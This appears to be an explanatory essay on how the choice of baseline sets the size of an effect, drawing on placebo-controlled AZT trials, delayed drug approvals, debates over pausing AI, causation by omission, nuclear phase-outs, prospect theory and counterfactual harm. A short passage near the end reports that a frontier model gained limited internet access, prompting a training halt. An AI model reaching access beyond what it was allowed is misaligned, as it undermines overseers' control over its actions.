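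Thailand also hosted the kind of trial that Lurie and Wolfe wanted. Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000), in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, gave AZT to all 1,437 women and varied how long mothers and babies took it. They dropped the shortest course when 10.5 per cent of babies on it had acquired HIV, compared with 4.1 per cent on the longest. Shortening only the baby's treatment made no clear difference. The results were useful to any country that could afford to treat mothers for longer. But a country with $50 to spend on each woman needed to know how a short course compared with no treatment, which a trial that treated everyone could not measure.

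After the Bangkok result, CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of its trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered everyone there the short course. The AIDS activist Spencer Cox treated the result as a vindication in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*, while Public Citizen thought it confirmed that the placebo group had been unnecessary.

The two sides' arguments about cost applied to different decision-makers. Giving the long course to everyone in the placebo group would have cost about $160,000, which American agencies could pay. Treating the roughly 20,000 women with HIV who gave birth in Thailand each year would have cost about $16 million a year with the long course and about $1 million with the short course. A health ministry could truthfully say that it did not have the option of providing the long course. The researchers in Bangkok could have provided it, so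 their choice of a placebo had a large effect compared with an available alternative.

### A heart drug that arrived late

Regulators face a similar choice whenever they delay a drug. In November 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved timolol for people who had survived a heart attack. Timolol is a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and reduces its workload. Earlier that year, Norwegian researchers had reported a trial of 1,884 survivors in which 98 people died on timolol and 152 on placebo.

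Estimates at the time suggested that the drug would save 7,000 to 10,000 American lives a year. The economist David Friedman pointed out that doctors abroad had been using beta-blockers for more than ten years, and concluded that the FDA's delay had caused nearly 100,000 deaths.

That figure compares what happened with a world in which American doctors gave beta-blockers to heart attack survivors throughout the 1970s. But American doctors could already prescribe another beta-blocker, propranolol, which the FDA had approved in the 1960s for other conditions. Few doctors anywhere had strong evidence then that these drugs prevented deaths after a heart attack. Practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain, damaged some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. If we count only the months between the Norwegian report and the approval, the same yearly estimate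 gives roughly 5,000 deaths. Smaller trials in the 1970s had also suggested a benefit, so a fair figure may lie between 5,000 and the original estimate.

Even 5,000 deaths is a large effect of a decision to wait. People readily accept that waiting has large effects when it turns out well. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal for withholding the drug, which she would not have earned if withholding it had no effect.

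### The cost of delaying AI

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar case about AI in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He expects advanced AI to bring much faster medical progress and much greater wealth to people alive today. If he is right, many people whom the technology would have saved will die during a delay. He estimates that a decade's delay would result in nearly a billion such deaths.

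Barnett also denies that caution is a neutral starting point. A person can be cautious by staying at home, but a society can be cautious only by restricting people who would otherwise go on building, usually through laws and penalties. He would rather presume that people are free to innovate and require those who want restrictions to justify them.

His essay gives another reason to treat the two effects as comparable in size. Almost every story in which AI kills everyone depends on the AI being extraordinarily capable. An AI that could design microscopic machines to destroy humanity could presumably also design them to repair ageing bodies. People who fear AI because of its power should therefore also expect to give up a great deal by not having it.

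This argument works for how good or bad the outcome could be, but it leaves open how likely each outcome is. A commenter named Aaron objected that curing ageing is a narrow goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of pursuing almost any sufficiently ambitious goal. Greater capability makes a wider range of outcomes possible, but someone still has to direct the AI towards the good ones.

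Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, thought Barnett was too confident about the medicine. He recalled that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, and laboratory work takes time however clever the designer is. AI that arrived in 2030 might therefore change few prescriptions before the early 2040s. This weakens Barnett's case less than it seems to, because if cures always arrive twelve years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year. The people who die as a result are patients in the 2040s. The lag makes delay less harmful only if trials, factories and regulators limit progress so much that having the AI sooner wouldn't bring the cures much sooner.

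Guthmann also objected that Barnett treats the distant harms of AI as unknowable while taking its benefits for granted. Barnett can reply that he is weighing near-term effects on both sides, but it is far from certain that AI will cure the diseases of old age within a few decades. Barnett himself says that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years.

Delay would also do less harm if specialised AI could provide the cures without the danger, as Grace suggested. Barnett rejected a similar suggestion in the comments. He expects programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for health than general-purpose systems that can replace workers across the economy, because medicine depends on many other industries. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed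 large plants for making liquid helium. He also thinks the same abilities make general AI both useful and dangerous, in which case people cannot avoid the danger and still keep most of the benefit.

None of this shows that delay is wrong, and Barnett says he would accept a short delay that greatly reduced the risk of extinction. He opposes slowing down because he also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk. For the second belief he cites planes, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer as people used them widely and fixed the faults that appeared. As the commenter titotal observed, people adapt more easily when a technology spreads gradually, so this history is an odd reason to want AI to go faster. Accidents with these technologies also left most people alive to fix the faults, which extinction would not.

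Barnett gives little weight to the very distant future because he thinks nobody can predict it. Some longtermists conclude that not building AI would be a disaster because they give the distant future enormous weight. Longtermists believe that future people matter morally, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Some longtermists argue that a future without advanced AI would be a catastrophe of the second kind. Humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ended it. Without AI, people might never settle other planets or protect themselves against such disasters. If that future contained only a billionth of the value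 humanity could have achieved, it would score 0.000000001 on a scale where the best future scores 1 and extinction this century scores roughly 0. Compared with a future that achieved half of humanity's potential, which would score 0.5, never building AI and going extinct would be almost equally large losses.

The figure of a billionth is only illustrative. The argument assumes that people could not reach the better future by slower means, and it applies only if they never build advanced AI. Over millions of years, a 50-year pause would lose almost nothing, and it would be well worth it if it made extinction even slightly less likely. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste*, the older essay that Barnett is answering. So longtermists who accept the argument have reason to fear a pause that becomes permanent, but much less reason to share Barnett's concern about each year of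 delay.

### Everyone who did not water the plant

If declining to build AI causes the deaths that AI would have prevented, it is hard to say which other failures to act also count as causes. The philosopher Helen Beebee's *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) describes a woman called Flora who usually waters her neighbour's orchids. Flora stops, and the orchids die. Most people would say that her failure to water them caused their death. But the orchids would also have survived if any of the other neighbours, or a visiting head of state, had watered them.

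In *Causation by Omission* (2005), Sarah McGrath describes a case in which Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. If the plant died because Barry failed to water it, it seems to have died because everyone else failed to water it too. McGrath presents this as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than people ordinarily believe.

This view also gives absurd totals when several people could have acted. Suppose ten neighbours were at home and any of them could have saved Alice's plant by watering it. Compared with watering it, each neighbour's choice led to the loss of one plant, so the ten choices add up to ten dead plants, though Alice had only one. Similarly, if any one of ten governments could have brought a cure forward by a year, each could be held responsible for a full year of deaths.

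Beebee's own answer is that omissions are never causes. Mentioning Flora helps explain why the orchids died, but only events can cause things, and her not watering them was not an event. This view avoids counting the visiting head of state as a cause, but it also rules out clear cases of causation. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns removes a catch that holds back a spring, so the bullet flies because something is no longer stopping it. If absences cannot be links in a causal chain, someone who shoots a person dead with such a gun does not cause the death. David Lewis, by contrast, accepted that all the omissions are causes. He thought we rarely mention most of them because there is usually no point.

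Someone can think that declining to act has large effects without settling this dispute, because the claim can be about the difference between two outcomes, whether or not anyone caused either of them. The claim still needs a limit, and there are two obvious candidates.

A defender of this view could count only the options open to the person deciding. A stranger without a key to Alice's house cannot water her plant, so its death isn't part of the effect of anything he chooses. The limit also has to account for what people know. Most people are physically able to turn a safe's dial to the right combination, but someone who doesn't know the combination cannot simply choose to open the safe.

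This matters for AI because anyone who tries to build a superintelligence today takes a gamble, with some chance of curing cancer and some chance of catastrophe. The effect of not building should be measured against that gamble, including the deaths it might cause. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company may change very little, because someone else will take it. The gap between acting and declining is as large as Barnett supposes only for a decider who can speed up or hold back the technology, such as several governments acting together.

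If we count only the options people had, each neighbour who had a key still has a large effect by staying at home. The same is true of the chemist who spends her weekends reading novels, since she could have been in the laboratory. A defender who uses this limit has to accept that many quiet weekends have large effects, and needs another way to decide whether anyone should feel bad about them. The sum of the ten neighbours' effects is less troubling, since there is no reason to add figures that each assume the other nine stay at home.

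The second way to limit omissions is to count only departures from a norm, which is roughly McGrath's solution. Barry's failure to water the plant caused its death because he had promised to water it, which made watering it the norm for him. The stranger's failure to water it did not, because he had made no promise. This matches what most people would say about both men. It also excludes what the chemist leaves undone while reading, since reading departs from no norm.

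But the defender must then know what people are supposed to do before working out what effects their inaction has. In the AZT dispute, the two sides relied on different norms. Giving a placebo departed from the Declaration of Helsinki, which called for the best proven treatment, but not from the local standard of care. The declaration's norm later became less strict. *The debate over placebo controls continues* recounts that in October 2001 the World Medical Association clarified that a placebo could be acceptable despite a proven treatment, for instance where there were compelling scientific reasons. That clarification could not change a baby's risk of infection, even if it changed what researchers owed the mother.

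For AI, what counts as an effect depends almost entirely on which norm is chosen. Nobody has promised patients a superintelligence, so if only broken promises count, declining to build one has no effect on them. If the norm is that companies may develop what they like, which is close to Barnett's presumption of liberty, a ban departs from the norm and its effects include the deaths during the delay. A supporter of the ban could instead start from a norm against exposing people to a deadly risk without asking them, in which case the companies depart from the norm.

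## The view that nothing stays the same whatever is chosen

Under a worldwide ban on advanced AI, people would still find new uses for the AI that already exists, and they would go on ageing, fighting wars and heating the planet. Some people conclude that no option, not even a placebo, leaves things unchanged, and that the no-change option is just a different set of changes.

### The safe stasis fallacy

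In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, the risk researcher David Manheim describes the mistake of assuming that if a technology stays as it is, society will too. He wrote it for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He adapts the idea from the writer Anslow, who criticised the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration".

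*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* comes close to this assumption. It argues that if everyone stopped building superintelligence tomorrow, nobody would need to worry about the nightmare scenarios it might bring. That is true, but it would be a mistake to add that life would then stay as safe as it is now.

Manheim expects plenty of trouble from AI even if progress stopped today. People would still use existing models to spread disinformation, and businesses would still use them to automate work. He doubts that the pressure on artists, writers and middle-class jobs would ease even if the world undid the last five years of AI progress. But the world would then lack the productivity gains that might pay for a universal basic income.

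Manheim thinks both stopping and continuing carry risks, and he doesn't conclude that faster is better. He thinks someone could accept everything he says about stagnation and still want to shut AI development down. Others might speed it up, or develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. When a commenter suggested that friendly AGI should replace corrupt human governments, Manheim replied that nobody knows how to build one, and that undirected progress won't fix bad government.

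Another commenter worried that companies could use the argument to defend harmful products. An oil company can always claim that its next fuel will be clean, and nobody can disprove the claim while the company keeps polluting.

### What replaced the closed reactors

Manheim's main example is the movement against nuclear power. Its members weren't campaigning for coal, but he argues that delaying nuclear power meant burning more coal to meet the demand for electricity. Researchers have since measured what happened in two countries that closed their reactors.

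After a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the German government immediately shut almost half of the country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning and hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

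Their first version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of this came from 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The Washington Examiner, in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, put the pollution part at $8.7 billion, or about $8 million per death. Much of the total therefore depends on how much economists think is worth spending to prevent a death. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and most of that still comes from deaths.

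Anyone who looked only at how Germany changed over time would miss these deaths. German power stations burned less coal in 2019 than in 2011 because wind and solar power had grown, but they would have burned even less if the reactors had kept running. According to *Out of phase*, a summary from emLab, the researchers' group in California, this holds through 2019 even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

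Later estimates vary. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, puts the total at 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. At 1,100 deaths a year, the total would have reached 5,800 in little more than five years, but the closures took twelve. WePlanet, a campaign group, calculates that Germany had lost 1,100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity by March 2026, about two years of national demand, assuming every reactor would have kept running. Such estimates become less reliable over longer periods, because Germans might have built fewer wind farms if they had kept their reactors. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi, quoted in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have once it gives up fossil fuels.

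The closures also removed the danger of an accident at those plants. If coal smoke kills 1,100 people a year, an accident killing 10,000 would have to happen about once every nine years to kill as many people. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that the higher prices led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The economists estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

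In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought the higher prices had probably killed more people than that within four years, if their estimates held for the whole country. The revised abstract of their study omits this comparison, which was a poor guide to the decision to stop Japan's other reactors. The accident had already happened by then, so its toll was the same whether or not they were stopped. The deaths from the cold should be compared with the harm that running those reactors would probably have done. Most of the accident's toll also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

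The evidence supports Manheim's point about electricity, since demand hardly fell and coal plants were available to meet it. It is less clear what would replace advanced AI. If companies in one country stopped and companies elsewhere built it instead, the danger would remain, as it does when one fuel replaces another. If everybody stopped, people would rely on ordinary software and human workers, and neither is known to pose a risk of human extinction.

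A commenter who had worked as a regulator in both industries thought nuclear power was a poor example, and credited decades of protest with the strict rules that made nuclear plants so safe. If so, the campaigners made nuclear power safer, but Aaronson (2023), in *Should GPT exist?*, also blames them for helping to cause the climate crisis. He adds that they would have saved civilisation if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age.

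### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee such twists, and he sees this as a reason to go ahead with AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble outside history, physically safe under American dominance and without radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and thinks the wars and rivalries of the 2020s might end the physical safety.

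Cowen argues that nobody can choose to prolong the quiet years, because they will end anyway. He therefore asks whether people will get anything in return for the upheaval, rather than whether to go ahead. He thinks AI offers a great deal, including help against other threats to human survival, and that waiting would let China take the lead.

Cowen uses the printing press much as others use industrialisation. Nobody in Gutenberg's day knew that presses would print the works of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press. He thinks people who argue themselves into fearing AI have fallen for an illusion of predictability. It is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed society would hold together, so people become gloomier the longer they talk about the future. He therefore treats every specific scenario, including extinction,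 as unlikely.

Part of this argument is circular. Cowen expects the long period without radical technology to end mainly because of AI, so he can't also use the end of that period as a reason not to stop AI. He needs a separate argument that people couldn't stop AI, or that something else would be just as disruptive. He mentions biomedicine as a possibility but doesn't pursue it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, doubts that the quiet period ever existed, because in his lifetime people went from using rotary telephones to spending most of their day online. He agrees that things cannot stay as they are. Cowen had imagined a critic asking him whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone must eventually fly, they should work on a safer plane first.

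Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He calls it a fallacy to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would not be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

Alexander tries several ways to rescue the argument. One is to reason from past inventions, none of which has killed everyone. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, so using those precedents instead would suggest near-certain doom. Another is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give extinction a one per cent chance. But anybody could halve that chance by thinking of a hundred more outcomes, so the length of the list isn't evidence. Alexander's own estimate was a 33 per cent chance that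 AI would cause human extinction, and he wanted Cowen to give a figure too.

Alexander was a little unfair to Cowen, who had said that the bad disruptions would be large and that the outcome would be good only on balance. Alexander's own rule, which gives a statement a 50 per cent chance when we know nothing about it, also has a problem. The aliens might want to trade, to study people or to kill them, and those three aims can't each be 50 per cent likely if they exclude one another. Still, his main objection holds, because Cowen's advice to go ahead with advanced AI depends on how likely disaster is, even if that likelihood can only be guessed.

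Alexander's reply doesn't show that people can keep the world as it is. He and Cowen could agree that both options lead somewhere unfamiliar and still disagree about which is more dangerous. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner bases a third option on the Covid pandemic, when governments could do better by speeding up vaccines while people wore masks than by locking down permanently or letting the virus spread. For AI, he proposes a crash programme of research into making it do what people intend.

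### What happens during an AI pause

The most obvious change during a pause is that other developers may carry on. If one country stops alone, its rivals can catch up, which was Shulman's objection to a pause by the United States. Mowshowitz answers that people who assume a race make it faster and less safe. He supposes, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it first. On those figures racing might be right, but he wants its supporters to admit that it would be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done.

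A worldwide agreement would deal with the rivals but would change politics. Governments would have to track advanced chips and data centres, and watch more people as computing became cheaper. Opponents of a long pause fear that enforcing it would eventually require a global police state. Supporters point to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which has largely worked without a world government. That precedent is more encouraging for a pause of a few years than for one lasting decades, because for now the largest training runs still need enormous data centres.

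Hardware also improves during a pause. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that in computer vision, better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued through a three-year ban on large training runs, a company could afterwards get about 37 times as much from the same money (2.3 times from cheaper hardware and 16 times from better algorithms). It might then make a sudden leap in capability, leaving little time for anyone to react.

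Computing would also become cheaper without a pause, so the pause would not create the 37-fold gain, but it could compress several years of progress into the months after it ended. The leap would be smaller if the pause covered research on algorithms, or if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't use them for larger models.

People disagree most about safety research. Opponents of a pause argue that researchers need powerful models to study. Before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on AI safety had nothing resembling a general intelligence to test, and much of their theory turned out to be of little use for later systems. Supporters answer that researchers still understand today's models poorly and could spend years studying them without building stronger ones. Critics of current methods also doubt that making a model behave politely has changed its goals. If they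 are right, faster progress would bring more research that doesn't solve the problem. A pause would help most if researchers already had good ideas but too little time to test them.

People also disagree about whether the danger comes from keeping technology at its current level or from advancing it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* considers the possibility that the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the present level carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and further progress would remove it. The total risk is about 5 per cent if that progress takes 50 years and about 10 per cent if it takes 100. A society that never progresses will almost certainly die out eventually. On this assumption, slowing down doesn't make people safer in the long run.

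But much of the risk may come from the step to a new technology, which Gan counts separately, and people can use a pause to make that step safer. Taking the step and waiting are probably both risky. The case for a pause is strongest if the step to superintelligence is far more dangerous than a few more years with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and existing AI.

OpenAI has recently halted some of its work twice, both times briefly. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

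These halts show that a leading company can stop for a specific reason and start again. They are only weak evidence against the fear that every pause becomes permanent, because OpenAI could end its own pause whenever it liked. Germany's first moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 was meant to last three months but turned into the phase-out. A company can tell roughly when it has fixed a leak, but nobody knows what would prove a superintelligence safe. The September halt was also far too short to test the other worries. In eleven days, the price of computing usually falls by less than 1 per cent, and rivals can do little to close a gap.

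### Changes that happen under every option

The main reply to the idea that nothing stays the same is that many of the changes make no difference to the choice. A change that happens under every option adds the same amount to each, so it cancels out when we compare them.

Suppose a country with Germany's reactors was deciding in 2011 whether to close them. The 1,100 deaths in this table come from the first version of the German study, and the other figures are invented:

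| Deaths in a year from | 2011 | 2019 with reactors open | 2019 with reactors closed | Effect of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and heating fumes | 30,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Coal-fired power stations | 4,000 | 1,900 | 3,000 | 1,100 more |
| Nuclear accidents, on average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 fewer |
| Total | 34,050 | 25,950 | 27,000 | 1,050 more |

The largest change in the table is the 6,000 fewer deaths from traffic and heating fumes, but it is irrelevant to whether the reactors should close. A minister who closed them could truthfully announce that yearly deaths had fallen by 7,050, even though they would have fallen by 8,100 if the reactors had stayed open.

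Several of Manheim's examples cancel out in the same way. If existing models will spread disinformation whether or not companies build stronger ones, that harm is no argument against a pause. Productivity gains do count, because a pause would reduce them. Stronger models might also produce more persuasive disinformation, which would count in favour of a pause. The decline of American power that Cowen fears counts only to the extent that AI would slow or speed it.

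Changes that would happen whether or not advanced AI is built cancel out when the two choices are compared, but they can still weaken the case for caution in one respect. Some people prefer not to build advanced AI because they expect the world to remain familiar without it. If the world will change beyond recognition anyway, they lose this reason, though not building advanced AI may still be much safer than building it.

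The subtraction also assumes that the changes add up, but the chances of surviving different dangers multiply. Suppose advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving all other dangers this century. Building AI that does nothing about those dangers reduces the overall chance of survival from 50 to 45 per cent. In a world with no other dangers, the same AI would reduce it from 100 to 90 per cent, twice the loss.

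AI might also protect people from the other dangers, as Cowen hopes. If it raised the chance of surviving them from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, so building it would make humanity safer. But if people already had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the other dangers, building even an AI that removed all of them would lower the overall chance to 90 per cent.

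## How the choice of baseline sets the size of an effect

The minister in the reactor example could report 7,050 fewer deaths a year or 1,050 more, depending on the baseline. But either baseline leads to the same decision, as long as the minister uses it for both options, because the difference between them stays the same: closing the reactors results in 1,050 more deaths a year than the other option.

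The baseline also makes no difference to the decisions of anyone who chooses by expected value alone. Some other decision rules do depend on the baseline, and anyone who follows one has to defend the baseline as well as the rule.

### Why the baseline cancels

Write V(a) for the expected value of option a. Its effect against a baseline b is then V(a) − V(b).

As with building and not building, swapping the option and the baseline only flips the sign. Now compare two options, a and b, with some third thing, c. The gap between their effects is

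(V(a) − V(c)) − (V(b) − V(c)) = V(a) − V(b).

V(c) appears once with each sign, so it cancels whatever c is. The baseline c could be last year, an ideal future or a world that could never exist, as long as we subtract the same number from the value of every option.

Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which will earn £70,000, or barley, which will earn £50,000:

| Baseline | Effect of wheat | Effect of barley | Wheat's lead |
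|---|---|---|---|
| An empty field (£0) | +£70,000 | +£50,000 | £20,000 |
| Last year's crop (£60,000) | +£10,000 | −£10,000 | £20,000 |
| The neighbour's crop (£100,000) | −£30,000 | −£50,000 | £20,000 |

Wheat is £20,000 ahead of barley in every row, but which crop has the larger effect depends on the baseline. Wheat has the larger effect if the baseline is an empty field, the two effects are equal in size if it is last year's crop, and barley has the larger effect if it is the neighbour's crop, because barley falls further short of it. A farmer who wants the most money should plant wheat whichever baseline is used.

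Similarly, someone who wants to maximise expected value doesn't need to ask whether not building advanced AI is a large effect. They estimate V for building and for not building, then choose the option with the higher estimate. Both estimates are very hard to make, and choosing a baseline doesn't make either easier.

The cancellation fails if the baseline changes between options. A farmer who compares wheat with the neighbour's crop (−£30,000) and barley with an empty field (+£50,000) will wrongly plant barley. People can make the same mistake about AI if they count every death it causes by comparing building it with the world as it is today, but count no deaths under a ban because they compare the ban with what would have happened anyway.

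### When losses count for more than gains

In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that people judge an option by its gains and losses from some reference point, not by the total they will end up with. They also argued that a loss usually weighs more than a gain of the same size.

In one of their experiments, people imagined that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds, then chose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. 84 per cent took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69 per cent gambled. The two groups had different starting amounts, but both were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

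Kahneman and Tversky explained this result by people's declining sensitivity as gains and losses grow. Giving losses extra weight can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a patient counts every lost year of life double. Drug A will give him 12 more years for certain. Drug B is equally likely to give him 5 or 21, an average of 13.

| Baseline | Drug A | Drug B | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, which he would get untreated | +7 | (0 + 16) ÷ 2 = +8 | B |
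| 12 years, because he already takes A | 0 | (−14 + 9) ÷ 2 = −2.5 | A |
| 21 years, which he had been hoping for | −18 | (−32 + 0) ÷ 2 = −16 | B |

Someone who maximised expected years would take B every time. This patient takes A if he is already on it, because the middle baseline turns one of B's outcomes into a loss and the other into a gain. When the outcomes are all gains or all losses, counting losses double does not affect his choice.

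Even when a choice involves no risk, a change of reference point can reverse how people rank options that have both advantages and disadvantages. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, report that such reversals happen often and explain them by the extra weight people give to losses and disadvantages.

In an invented example, a world with advanced AI might score 10 points for medicine and 4 for people's control over their own affairs, while a world without it scores 6 and 7. If losses feel twice as large as gains, people in the world without AI would refuse to switch, because they would gain 4 points but lose 3, which would feel like 6. People in the world with AI would also refuse, because they would gain 3 points but lose 4, which would feel like 8. Both populations would sincerely prefer the world they already had, even though they were comparing the same two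 worlds. Bader found much the same pattern in Cohen's bias towards existing things.

Kahneman and Tversky described how people choose and did not recommend choosing that way. Any pain people feel at losing things doesn't justify giving losses extra weight, because that pain is part of the outcome and belongs in V, along with the years of life and everything else. Once V includes it, the baseline cancels again. This argument doesn't refute Cohen's view, which rests on the worth of the things themselves rather than on anyone's distress at losing them.

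### Harm compared with a default action

A rule against causing harm also needs a baseline, because someone has to decide what the victim would otherwise have had. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) set out to define harm precisely enough for an AI system to calculate it.

Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Eighty patients recover with either treatment, so someone who looks only at the recovery rate will have no preference. Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. About 10 of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without treatment.

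Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula by comparing each patient's actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm is the average shortfall, counting patients who did no worse as zero, and the expected benefit is the average improvement, counting patients who did no better as zero. Per 100 patients, treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10.

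Both treatments therefore come out 30 ahead of no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's effect against the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Expected value depends only on this difference, so anyone who maximises it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for equal extra benefit. Someone who wants to avoid harm can subtract λ times the harm from the expected value, using a larger λ the more strongly they want to avoid it.

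This makes the choice depend on the default. The table shows how many patients in 100 each treatment harms, assuming that how a patient would respond to one treatment reveals nothing about how they would respond to the other:

| Default action | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 16 | 0 |

The top row comes from the paper, and the other two follow from the same figures. If treatment 2 is the default, 20 patients still die on treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have cured 16 of them. With λ equal to 1 and the same recovery rates throughout, treatment 1 beats treatment 2 by 80 to 70 when the default is no treatment, but loses by 64 to 80 when the default is treatment 2.

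Richens and colleagues think the user of the formula has to choose the default, and they offer no general method for doing so. A medical researcher likewise has to say what a drug is being compared with. They suggest using a placebo as the default when judging whether a medicine is harmful, and standard practice when judging whether a doctor was negligent. By this definition, a bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient to die causes no harm, because leaving the patient is the bystander's default. Richens and colleagues add that it may still be reprehensible. A doctor who was supposed to give treatment 1 and gives nothing does cause harm.

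A philosophers' example about golf clubs also shows how the baseline matters. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of clubs, she has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them from him is a harm, even though he goes home without clubs in both cases.

The default action can never cause harm, because the formula compares it with itself. In the infection example, the placebo harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms at least 50 patients in 100 if the default is the cure. Someone who makes not building advanced AI the default therefore guarantees that not building counts as harmless, however many people die of diseases that the AI would have cured. That is a legitimate way to use the word "harm", but it isn't evidence that not building is safe.

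Another of their examples shows how avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. Alice invests $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that also penalises the spread of returns never picks the clever trade, because adding $10 to every outcome doesn't change the spread. If it is averse enough to risk, it shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

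The last result depends on the default. If the default were instead to keep the $80 in cash, leaving the investment alone would harm Alice whenever the return fell below $80, which would happen about 42 per cent of the time. The assistant would then have a reason to sell, even though Alice's money and the market were the same.

The baseline is also hard to choose when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had held back. To capture the intuition that Alice still harmed him, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the comparison, so that she doesn't rob Bob in the imagined world either. They don't recommend this in every case. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can spare him only by shooting him, they think the comparison should include what Eve would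 have done.

An AI company that defends itself by saying a rival would have built the same system is in a position like Alice's. Its effect is small if the baseline includes the rival's system and large if it doesn't. Someone choosing by expected value should include the rival's system, because the rival would really build it. Someone asking whether the company itself did something harmful may reasonably leave it out.

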